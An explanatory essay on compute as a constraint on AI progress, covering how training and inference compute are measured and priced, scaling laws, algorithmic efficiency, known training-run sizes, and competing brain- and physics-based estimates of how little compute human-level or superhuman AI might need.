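# Compute as a Bottleneck on AI Progress: How Efficient Intelligence Can Become, Frontier Versus Cheaper Models, and Limits on Capital

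## What compute is and how AI efficiency is measured

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI systems. Much of the progress of the past decade has come from developers using more of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI statistics, estimates that the compute behind the leading language models (the kind of system that ChatGPT and Claude run on) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of fourfold to sixfold. That growth takes specialised chips, electricity and a lot of money, and people disagree about whether it has to continue. Some expect better algorithms to make AI so efficient that a handful of chips would be enough. Others think that finding those algorithms will itself require large computers and somebody willing to pay for them.

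### Operations, chips and dollars

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Counts are so large that researchers write them in shorthand, where 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. An increase from 1e25 to 1e26 is one order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. FLOP measures the total amount of work and is often confused with the similar-looking FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second.

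Most AI computation runs on graphics chips (GPUs) or on chips built for the same kind of arithmetic. AI, like video games, needs enormous numbers of simple calculations done at once. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, manufacturers were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since the start of that year. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a top speed of about 9.89e14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. It also serves as a unit for measuring a company's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from about 103,000 two years earlier.

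Turning operations into money takes one formula. Jean-Stanislas Denain and Cheryl Wu of Epoch AI use it to price training runs (Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*):

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches on a real job. Chips fall short of their top speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% utilisation for ordinary training on the H800, a version of the H100 with weaker memory and connections, and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. A job of 2e25 FLOP, roughly the size of the one that produced GPT-4, needs 16 million chip-hours at 35% utilisation, which cost $32 million at $2 an hour. With 10,000 chips, it would take 67 days. At 15% utilisation and the same hourly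 price, the job costs about $75 million. Converting a FLOP count to a price, or a price to a FLOP count, therefore requires assumptions about both utilisation and the rental price.

### Where a company's compute goes

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting those numbers using data. The final training run produces the model that the company releases. Before and during that run, researchers also use experiment compute to test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data, and train models that nobody outside the company sees. Inference compute is the compute used to run the finished model each time somebody uses it.

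The best full breakdown of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. From press reports of documents shown to investors, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of the R&D compute spending. So about 7% of the total went to the runs that produced released models, a little over a quarter to inference, and the remaining two thirds to other R&D.

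These numbers are uncertain. The documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last quarter. They list research compute as $1 billion spread over "multiple years", which Epoch AI took to mean two years, so it doubled the figure. Without the doubling, the final runs would still come to only about 12% of R&D. Denain and Wu also found low shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax (22.6%) and Z.ai (12.3%), which published their accounts when they went public. All these shares measure spending. Experiments probably take a smaller share of operations than of spending, because chips sit idle more during experiments than during a carefully tuned final run.

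Newer figures are less detailed. In Epoch AI's explorer, OpenAI's 2025 compute is split roughly evenly between R&D and inference. For Anthropic, the maker of Claude, the figures come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and the outlet estimates that at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds, went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't separate final training from experiments.

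In most statistics, "training compute" means the final run alone, which can shrink while a developer's total R&D compute grows. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

### Two rules for estimating the cost of a model

Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. For the standard designs, two rules give the number of operations fairly well:

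- training costs about 6 × parameters × training tokens
- running costs about 2 × parameters for each token

The 2 counts the operations a model performs with each parameter to process a token, which are one multiplication and one addition to a running sum. Training also does this, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, or about 4 operations per parameter, which brings the total to about 6.

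Suppose a developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes 6 × 1e11 × 1e13 = 6e24 FLOP. Writing one token takes 2e11 FLOP, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2e14, about a fifth of a second's work for an H100 at top speed. That is about one 30-billionth of the compute used in training. Inference will have used as much compute as training once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it was trained on, which is 30 trillion here. A model that writes long chains of reasoning before it answers reaches that point sooner.

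Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only these active parameters count in either rule. The running rule also leaves out the extra work of looking back over a long text. Its biggest omission is the time a chip spends fetching parameters from memory, which is often longer than the time it spends on arithmetic when generating text. FLOP/s is therefore a poor guide to how many users a data centre can serve. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announces Jason Li's Inference Performance Index of November 2026, which compares chips by their memory and the links between chips as well as their speed.

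### Scaling laws

Developers keep paying for larger training runs because they can predict, within limits, the loss of the resulting model. Loss measures how badly a model guesses the next token of a text it hasn't seen. Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs* explains a scaling law as an equation for how loss falls as a quantity such as training compute rises.

The equation is a power law: loss is proportional to compute raised to a small negative exponent. Take 0.05 as the size of the exponent, for illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. The next cut of 11% takes another factor of ten, and this time the factor applies to a budget that is already ten times larger. Equal steps of improvement need equal multiples of compute. With this exponent, halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, about a million times. (Real curves also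 flatten towards a floor, since nobody can predict text perfectly.)

Researchers fit these curves to experiments that use a particular training method, so a scaling law can change when the method does. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published scaling laws that favoured very large models trained on comparatively few tokens. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues published the "Chinchilla" law, which recommended far fewer parameters for each training token. Epoch AI gives the switch to the Chinchilla law as one reason leading models became smaller. Developers who switched got a better model from the same number of operations on the same chips.

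### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

An improvement of that sort raises algorithmic efficiency, which means a method needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match the old one. If the old method needed 3e25 FLOP to reach some level of performance and the new one needs 1e25, the gain is 3.

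Effective compute multiplies the physical operations by the gain since some reference date. In the example, 1e25 FLOP of physical compute with the new method equals 3e25 FLOP of the old method. A developer who also buys ten times as many chip-hours has 1e26 FLOP of physical and 3e26 of effective compute. The same threefold gain can thus go into a better model for the same money or into an equally good one for a third of it. Researchers call the second use catch-up progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to match a capability that already exists. (Estimates of how fast it falls differ widely.)

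The multiplication implicitly assumes that a method's gain is the same in small and large runs. If a method saves more at large scale than at small, "a 3x gain" means little without the size of the run.

The choice of measure causes even more trouble. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports figures that Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, published in December 2026. They compare models' pretraining loss (their prediction error after the stage in which they learn to predict text) with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5. The later o3 has a loss of 0.902 and scores 149. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four, 0.876, but scores only 137. Most of the mismatch between loss and score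 comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks such as coding and receives feedback on the results. This stage can raise capability a great deal without changing the pretraining loss.

The step from GPT-4o to o1 brought no gain in efficiency when measured by pretraining loss, but a large one when measured by the capabilities index. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, citing loss figures that OpenAI had released in November to show that GPT-5.2 barely differs from GPT-4 in pretraining, although almost three years separate them. Loss also depends on how a developer cuts text into tokens and which text it tests, so figures from different companies are hard to compare. A claim that AI has become some number of times more efficient is hard to interpret without knowing which measure of performance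 the models had to match.

### How large the known training runs are

The usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is about 2e25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 3.8e25 for GPT-4o and 6.4e25 for GPT-4.5, though it marks both figures as low-precision. It estimates 4.6e26 for Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. The largest published estimate is Epoch AI's 5e26 or so for xAI's Grok 4, about 25 times the estimate for GPT-4. Grok 4 already held the record in September 2025, when RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 1e27 by June 2027.

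Epoch AI's own compute estimates for a single model can differ severalfold, so the "low-precision" label is accurate. To estimate the cost of GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, that comes to between 9e25 and 4e26 FLOP, well above the 6.4e25 in its other list. A rate of progress calculated from a few such models is subject to the same error.

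Nothing of comparable quality exists for the closed models of 2026, whose makers keep the details secret. The most informative statement comes from Anthropic's Kaplan, who disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and many far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later stages. A commenter there, Vladimir_Nesov, points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Even so, the figure is surprisingly low, because xAI had already exceeded it with Grok-3 in February 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 models are much more capable.

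OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may have used more training compute. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports a run of 90 to 120 days on about 100,000 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The article gives no FLOP count and no clear source for the duration. At plausible chip speeds and utilisation, the run would have used between 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP.

### Three questions that people confuse

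The minimum compute that intelligence needs in principle depends on the best possible algorithm, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Estimates usually start from the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. Today's training runs can only give an upper bound. If someone has trained a capable model with under 1e26 FLOP, then 1e26 FLOP is enough, but the true minimum could be slightly lower or many orders of magnitude lower.

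The compute needed to discover such methods is experiment compute, and the cost of the final run can be a badly misleading guide to it. backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as bad news for international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips, because a small unmonitored cluster might be enough. That follows if the cluster's owner already knows the method, but finding it is a separate expense. Anthropic spent nearly $6 billion on training, research and internal use in six months. Denain and Wu similarly note that a competitor who learns what works from the leaders might reproduce it for a fraction of the original cost. A low copying cost is therefore poor evidence that a method was cheap to discover, and a method that was expensive to discover may still be cheap to run.

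The effect of a slowdown in compute spending depends on money and timing as much as on algorithms. Chips already installed keep working when investment falls, so growth in compute suffers first, along with any progress that depended on that growth. A company in that position also has to decide which use of its compute to cut. Inference brings in revenue now, while the benefits of experiments come later, if at all.

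## How little compute superhuman intelligence could need: estimates from brains and physics

The lowest estimates come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him how much better algorithms alone could improve AI on existing hardware. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could probably write a program with human-level intelligence, running at human speed, for a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, though the program might have worse fine motor control. He also wouldn't be surprised if humans managed it on a home computer from 1995 after a hundred to a thousand years of work. Byrnes (2023) quotes the exchange in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and knows of no written argument for either estimate.

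One objection to the 286 is that it is too slow to process 640 by 480 video at 30 frames a second. A program that watches the world in real time has to do at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, and this video delivers 9.2 million pixels a second. Intel's 286s ran at up to 12.5 million clock cycles a second, and even a simple instruction takes two or more cycles, which leaves less than one instruction per pixel. Reducing the video to 100 by 100 pixels and 10 frames a second would get around this, because the chip would then have about 60 instructions for each pixel.

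The objection about memory is harder to answer. A 286 can use at most 16 MB, about the plain text of 16 long novels, and Byrnes doubts that this can hold enough knowledge to do what a human does. The chip is probably also too slow to work things out each time instead of storing them. A home computer from 1995 typically had 8 to 16 MB of memory, so it has much the same problem, except that it could also fetch data from its hard disk.

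Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, defends the weaker claim that a gaming PC with an RTX 4090, a graphics card Nvidia introduced in 2022, is enough for human-level AI. If he is right, human-level AI can run on hardware that ordinary people already own, and it matters little in practice whether a 286 could run it too.

### Counting the brain's operations

Neurons, the cells that do the brain's signalling, send each other brief electrical pulses called spikes across connections called synapses. Since the brain produces human intelligence, a computer that did equivalent work for every spike at every synapse should have enough arithmetic to do the same. Byrnes multiplies:

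1e14 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 FLOP per spike = 1e13 to 1e14 FLOP/s

An RTX 4090 has a peak speed of about 8.3e13 FLOP/s, near the top of the range. At 35% utilisation, it would do only 2.9e13 FLOP/s. Byrnes isn't worried by gaps of this size because he thinks the count is much too high.

His reason is that simulating a machine's parts takes far more computation than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can do so orders of magnitude more slowly by simulating a pocket calculator's chip transistor by transistor. In 2025 he added the example of the Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990 that ran at about 3 MHz. Emulators that were good enough to play games on ran on 25 MHz machines in the 1990s, but a programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful one struggled to run it on a 3,000 MHz PC. Byrnes thinks a program that used the brain's methods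 without simulating its cells might need 100 times less compute, which would bring the requirement down to between 1e11 and 1e12 FLOP/s, though he admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. Such a factor is hard to estimate because the overhead depends on how much detail the programmer thinks is necessary. For the console, it was about eightfold for a playable emulator and a thousandfold for a faithful one.

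He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 can run a human-level AI at human speed, and an 85% chance that a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 can run one at a fifth of human speed or faster. Human-level here means as good as the mathematician John von Neumann at inventing new science and technology.

Both probabilities assume that people already know how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) of this standard. They refer to the hardware it would need three years after that knowledge becomes widespread, or sooner if AI systems help improve the method and later if only a few people know it. Byrnes could therefore be right even if the first such system needs one of the largest data centres in the world. The 2033 figure also assumes that the chip industry carries on as usual. Neither probability estimates when somebody will find the method, and Byrnes is confident that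 finding it will take important new ideas.

His largest doubt is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain a lot of computation, compensate with bigger computers, and still not have found the principle a few years later.

### Where the higher estimates come from

The method of counting spikes comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and consulted more than 30 experts. He allows for more synapses than Byrnes does, and more arithmetic at each one.

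| | Byrnes | Carlsmith |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 1e14 | 1e14 to 1e15 |
| Spikes through each synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 1 to 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 1e13 to 1e14 | 1e13 to 1e17 |
| RTX 4090 cards at peak speed | 0.1 to 1.2 | 0.1 to 1,200 |

Byrnes traces the figure of 1e15 synapses to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that assumed all neurons have as many synapses as the large ones in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The number of FLOP per spike matters more, but there is less evidence about it. Byrnes cites a paper in which the branches of a neuron do little more than combine inputs with "and" and "or", which would take far less than one FLOP. He suspects that the branches do other things too.

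Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s, about the top speed of one H100, is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s, or about a million H100s, at less than 10%. He warns that the experts he spoke to may lean towards low numbers because of how he chose them.

His upper figure is close to a limit from physics. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3e-21 joules at room or body temperature, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, that is also the most operations the brain can do in a second. The real number is probably far lower. Byrnes points out that a spike uses energy all the way along a nerve fibre just to move a bit from one place to another.

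Carlsmith also tried scaling up from parts of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, but he gives those estimates less weight because nobody is sure how well the imitations match. Forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus are higher than his best guess. The median of 108 people's forecasts was that AI on a par with humans would need 3e17 FLOP/s five years after its first demonstration. Byrnes considers that at least 3½ orders of magnitude too high. He grants that the Metaculus question requires much less ability than von Neumann had, and that a wastefully large version of today's language models might meet its standard.

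### Whether the memory fits on one card

Carlsmith assumes that the computer has enough memory and can read it fast enough, so we can't tell from his figures which real machines would be sufficient. At one byte per synapse, the brain's 1e14 synapses would take up 100,000 GB, more than 4,000 times the 24 GB of memory on an RTX 4090.

Byrnes thinks synapses are the wrong thing to count, and that an adult brain stores at most about 10 GB of information. He starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose 175 billion parameters he guesses would compress to 100 GB. He also guesses that GPT-3 contains a hundred times as much knowledge as any person has about subjects such as grammar, celebrities and insects, so a person's share would be about 1 GB. Such knowledge takes up roughly a tenth of the cortex or more, which gives at most about 10 GB for the whole. As a check, permanently storing 100 bits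 every second for 25 years would also add up to 10 GB, which seems to him like a lot.

On these numbers the brain uses a thousand synapses for each bit. Part of the reason may be duplication, as in the visual cortex, where many small patches each have to learn to detect edges in their own part of the view, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere. But vision takes up only 18% of the cortex, and Byrnes says he has no similarly neat explanation for most of the rest. A commenter raised the more basic objection that the calculation takes the hardest part of the question for granted, because it assumes that a language model from 2022 already holds everything that human-level language requires.

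If the estimate of 10 GB is right, the AI's entire knowledge fits on an RTX 4090. The card can read 1,000 GB a second (its memory bandwidth), so it could go through all that knowledge 100 times a second. Human thought probably needs much less than that. People often fail to recall something until a friend prompts them, which suggests that most of what they know is not in use at any moment.

In June 2024 Byrnes raised the figure to 100 GB after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes did not change his 75% and 85% estimates, since he had already allowed for errors of this kind.

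A single card leaves less room for error than his probabilities suggest. Storing 100 GB takes five RTX 4090s, not counting working memory. Even if one card had the space, it could read that much only ten times a second, while five together could do it 50 times. A gaming PC with enough ordinary memory could store everything there and copy what it needs to the card, but the connection carries roughly 32 GB a second, so copying all 100 GB would take about three seconds. A single card is therefore enough only if the AI rarely needs most of its knowledge, or if the true figure is well below 100 GB. A few cards, or one large data-centre chip, would be enough without either assumption.

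### Cannell's case for a thousand chips

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has worked on graphics programming and neural networks, thinks Byrnes is off by two or three orders of magnitude. A synapse stores information where it computes, whereas a GPU has to fetch most of its data from separate memory. By Cannell's figures for 2022, a GPU can do about 1,000 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. It gets near its top speed only if it uses each number it fetches many times, and a single mind thinking one thought at a time allows little of that reuse. A comment on *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI* attributes the imbalance to geometry, because a flat chip's capacity for arithmetic grows with its area, while its connections to the outside grow only with the length of its edge.

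In his reply to Byrnes, Cannell assumes that a model with 1e14 synapses needs about one byte of data per operation. It would have to read 1e14 bytes a second, and an RTX 4090 can read 1e12, so it would need 100 cards. He adds that GPUs are built for dense matrices, so representing the brain's sparse connections by filling the gaps with zeroes would raise the compute needed to 1e17 FLOP/s.

His higher figure, about 1,000 GPUs, also comes from memory requirements. It would match storing one byte for each of 1e14 synapses on chips that hold 100 GB each. But his *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (Cannell, 2023) gives the brain's capacity as 10,000 GB, which would fit on 100 such chips. It also gives the brain's dense arithmetic as 1e16 FLOP/s, a tenth of what he told Byrnes. These differences make his estimates about as imprecise as the ones he criticises.

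A cluster of that size would be less wasteful than it sounds, because the chips could fetch a number once and use it for many copies of the same AI. The owner of 1,000 chips might get about 1,000 minds. Each mind would cost little, but a buyer would need the whole cluster to get even one.

Byrnes answers that the brain doesn't seem to gain much from its enormous storage. If storing knowledge compactly forced a machine to do more arithmetic, GPT-3 should need more FLOP than the brain for similar thinking. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3e11 FLOP to process and learn from one token, while the brain's language areas use 3e12 in 0.3 seconds. His GPT-3 figure looks too low, because at 6 FLOP per parameter it should be about 1e12, which shrinks GPT-3's advantage from tenfold to threefold. Cannell estimates 8e11 for GPT-3 and between 3e11 and 3e12 for the brain, which he calls roughly equal. Neither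 calculation shows the brain saving much arithmetic, though both rest on the guess that a token corresponds to about a third of a second of thought.

Cannell thinks the storage speeds up learning instead. GPT-3 trained on hundreds of times as much language as a person encounters, and a larger network can learn more from each example. Byrnes partly accepted this view in 2024. He now thinks a brain needs spare capacity to keep track of a vast number of unlikely hypotheses, in case evidence for one of them builds up. He expects this to matter in less than 1% of the brain's activity, so he thinks an AI could do most of its thinking with much less storage.

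The memory a working AI needs therefore depends a lot on whether it is still learning. A developer can compress a model that has finished learning, but Byrnes considers continuous learning essential for real AGI, which makes his single-card estimate harder to defend.

Estimates for copying the brain directly are higher still. *The Dimensionality Gap* (Mishra, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, estimates that a brain-scale emulation would need bandwidth above 1e15 bytes a second, about a thousand times what a current GPU provides, and about 6 megawatts of power. These figures are a poor guide to the minimum compute needed, because an emulation reproduces the brain's wiring whether or not the task requires it, much like simulating a calculator transistor by transistor to do arithmetic.

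### Whether the brain is already efficient

Cannell also doubts that anyone will find a much more efficient design than the brain. *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) quotes Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, partly because neurons have to pump thousands of ions to prepare for each spike. Yudkowsky concluded that much more efficient minds must be possible.

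Cannell answers in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that the limit doesn't apply to anything practical. If the brain does 1e14 synaptic operations a second on 10 watts, each one takes 1e-13 joules. A millionth of that is 1e-19 joules, the minimum energy for erasing about 33 bits. Cannell considers this too little to reliably perform an operation like a synapse's, which resembles a multiplication and an addition. Only reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might work with so little energy, and they would probably be large, slow or fragile.

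Even if Cannell is right, better software can reduce the number of operations a task takes without changing the energy each one uses. An AI can also use more power than a brain does. One reply to Cannell suggests that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Byrnes calculates that a computer using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost about $2 an hour in electricity, less than the minimum wage where he lives.

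On software, Cannell argues that if a design thousands of times better than neural networks existed, evolution or human engineers would probably have found it, because separate lineages of animals evolved similar neural circuits over hundreds of millions of years and engineers then arrived at neural networks too. This is decent evidence that neural networks are a good general approach. It's weaker evidence about science, because evolution never selected for scientific ability and was constrained by slow cells, limited food and a skull that had to fit through a birth canal.

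Chess shows that the human brain can use far more compute than necessary on a task it didn't evolve for. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, noted in 2018 that a network much smaller than an insect's brain can play chess far better than any human. Byrnes estimates that such a program has under 50 million parameters, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Christiano thought it conceivable that a mind as smart as a crow, but designed for science, would outcompete humans at research. Cannell replies that board games are such tiny worlds that a large brain is mostly wasted on them. He also points out that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that mastered chess and Go, trained on far more games of Go than any human plays in a lifetime. Science is presumably broader than chess and narrower than the whole of human life, but nobody knows where it falls between them.

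### Training on a human lifetime's compute

All these figures are for running an AI that already exists. Training one takes more compute, though judging by the brain, it may still take surprisingly little. Twenty years is about 6.3e8 seconds, so a brain that does 1e14 FLOP/s does about 6e22 FLOP by the age of 20. The usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute is about 300 times that. One RTX 4090 at top speed would need 24 years to do 6e22 FLOP, but 1,000 H100s at 35% utilisation would finish in about two days, for roughly $100,000 at $2 per chip-hour.

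Cannell's estimate is higher. He assumes a lifetime of 1e9 seconds (32 years) at 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP/s, which gives 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP, and raises this to 1e24 to 1e26 FLOP for GPUs, mainly to allow for their slower memory. In 2023 he expected AGI to need about as much training compute as GPT-4, and superintelligence to need far more. Anthropic disclosed a figure of under 1e26 FLOP for most of its 2026 models, which is consistent with his range but doesn't confirm it.

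People also use far less compute for learning, relative to working, than AI models do. Growing up to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain compute as one year of the engineer's work. Byrnes contrasts this with a ratio of several hundred million that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, suggested for AI. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 95,000 if a year's work means writing ten tokens a second without a break. That is much lower than Karnofsky's figure but still thousands of times the human ratio.

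One explanation, which Byrnes attributes to the researcher Carl Shulman, is that a human-sized brain would ideally learn for millions of years but doesn't live that long. Byrnes suspects that the brain learns differently enough that the scaling laws of language models don't apply. If so, someone who knew the brain's learning method could train an AGI on cheap, hard-to-trace hardware.

The lifetime figure of 6e22 FLOP doesn't include the evolutionary search that shaped the newborn brain over hundreds of millions of years. Byrnes thinks the brain's basic learning algorithm is fairly simple, so a small team could work out the necessary design by trial and error. Others think the brain has a great deal of finely tuned machinery, equivalent to what an algorithm might learn from millions of lifetimes. On that view, 20 years of compute would be far too little for a network that starts from nothing.

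### How much room physics leaves

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) tries to measure the remaining room for improvement. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, calls it a rough research note, and estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. The calculation goes like this:

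1. A human lifetime of learning takes 1e24 FLOP.
2. GPT-6 will take 1e29 FLOP, if the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 is as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If its computations are about as useful as the brain's, that leaves 5 orders of magnitude between them.
3. The brain isn't the limit either. Humans spend little of their lives on focused study, much of what they learn from is poor material, and evolution searches blindly. Davidson and Houlden, in a separate paper, put these and similar factors at another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude.
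4. The total is 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The second step already looks out of date. According to sketchy figures that Infobae reported, GPT-6 Astra took between 1e26 and 1e27 FLOP, only 2 to 3 orders of magnitude more than a human lifetime. That correction lowers the total to between 6 and 13 orders of magnitude, though using Byrnes's estimate of 6e22 FLOP for a lifetime would add back about one. Comparing FLOP also doesn't show whether the model can do what a human can, and Forethought acknowledges that GPT-6's computations might be more or less useful than a brain's.

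More than half of the 12 comes from the third step, which has the least support. The reasons for it are sensible, but they don't establish whether the brain wastes a factor of ten thousand or ten billion. Byrnes estimates that tasks irrelevant to AGI, such as smell, account for about a factor of 2, and allows a larger but uncertain factor because evolution never adapted the brain's design to science. Cannell thinks the brain has little waste of any kind.

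Taken literally, the estimate implies that something like GPT-6 could be trained with 1e17 FLOP, twelve orders of magnitude less than 1e29. One H100 can do that much computation in less than two minutes. By the usual rule for training, it is enough for a model with 100 million parameters and 170 million tokens of text. It's hard to believe that such a small model, trained on so little text, could be anything like GPT-6. Some of the gain may exist only at large scale, where better methods could turn a huge computer into something much smarter without cutting the compute needed for today's abilities by a factor of a trillion.

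The estimate for chips has a firmer basis. Forethought cites Epoch AI's estimate that current technology could improve energy efficiency by about another 200 times, or roughly 2 orders of magnitude. For the ultimate limit, Forethought again uses Landauer's limit, which permits about 3e20 bit erasures per joule. An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and outputs one erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a maximum of 3e19 FLOP per joule, compared with about 1e13 today. The difference is 6.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 6.

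Ten erasures per operation is a generous assumption. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers has a few hundred logic gates, and most of them discard information. At several hundred erasures per operation, the room for efficiency gains shrinks to about 5 orders of magnitude, before allowing for errors or data movement. Forethought notes that reversible computing could in principle go beyond the limit. In either case, more operations per joule would reduce the energy that intelligence needs, but not the number of operations. An AI held up by slow memory would benefit only if the memory improved too.

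### What the brain proves

The human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on 20 watts and can do science, so human-level intelligence does not physically require a data centre, at least in machines built like brains. Silicon chips work differently. There is strong evidence that a large cluster of them can do enough arithmetic for human-level intelligence, but much weaker evidence that one gaming card has enough memory. The brain offers no direct example of superhuman intelligence. Running a human-level AI faster or in many copies would outdo any single person, but nobody knows how much compute a fundamentally smarter mind would need.

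The brain is an existence proof, but it doesn't show how to build an equally efficient system. Neuroscientists can count synapses without knowing what the brain computes with them, and these FLOP estimates exclude the compute researchers would use on failed experiments while trying to find out.

An estimate of the brain's compute also doesn't tell us when human-level AI will arrive, although people have often used one to predict a date. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the brain performs about 1e13 operations a second, extended the trend in computer hardware, and predicted human-level AI for around 2010. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) imagines arguing with him about it. His imagined Moravec admits that any one figure may be off by a factor of ten, but insists that even two such errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. Moravec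 was nearly right about the hardware, which Yudkowsky says arrived in 2008, but nobody knew then what program to run on it.

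## Whether one new idea could make large clusters unnecessary

Byrnes thinks somebody will find the missing program, probably within 5 to 25 years, and that it won't need a large cluster. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes a scenario in which a small group uses cheap hardware and, with almost no warning, builds a superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at figuring things out in essentially every field. Yudkowsky and others used to call this scenario "foom", or a "brain in a box in a basement". Most AI safety researchers now consider it very unlikely or already disproved. By Byrnes's count, more than 95% of them expect today's language models to improve smoothly until they are superintelligent.

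### The argument for a simple core

Byrnes believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, a general learning method that can pick up almost any skill without anyone redesigning it. He cites as evidence the human cortex, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers. He thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The whole design has to fit in the rather small human genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets.

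He thinks language models lack this core. As evidence, he points out that people can found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, while the AI of 2025 couldn't without human help. The essay doesn't argue that later language models will fail too, but Byrnes gave his reasons for expecting this in an interview in February 2026. He said a language model gets most of its ability by imitating human text, so it does best where people have already written down something similar. He imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for thousands of years, with a virtual world to explore but no new human data. He doubts that they would keep inventing new knowledge and building on it, as humanity did.

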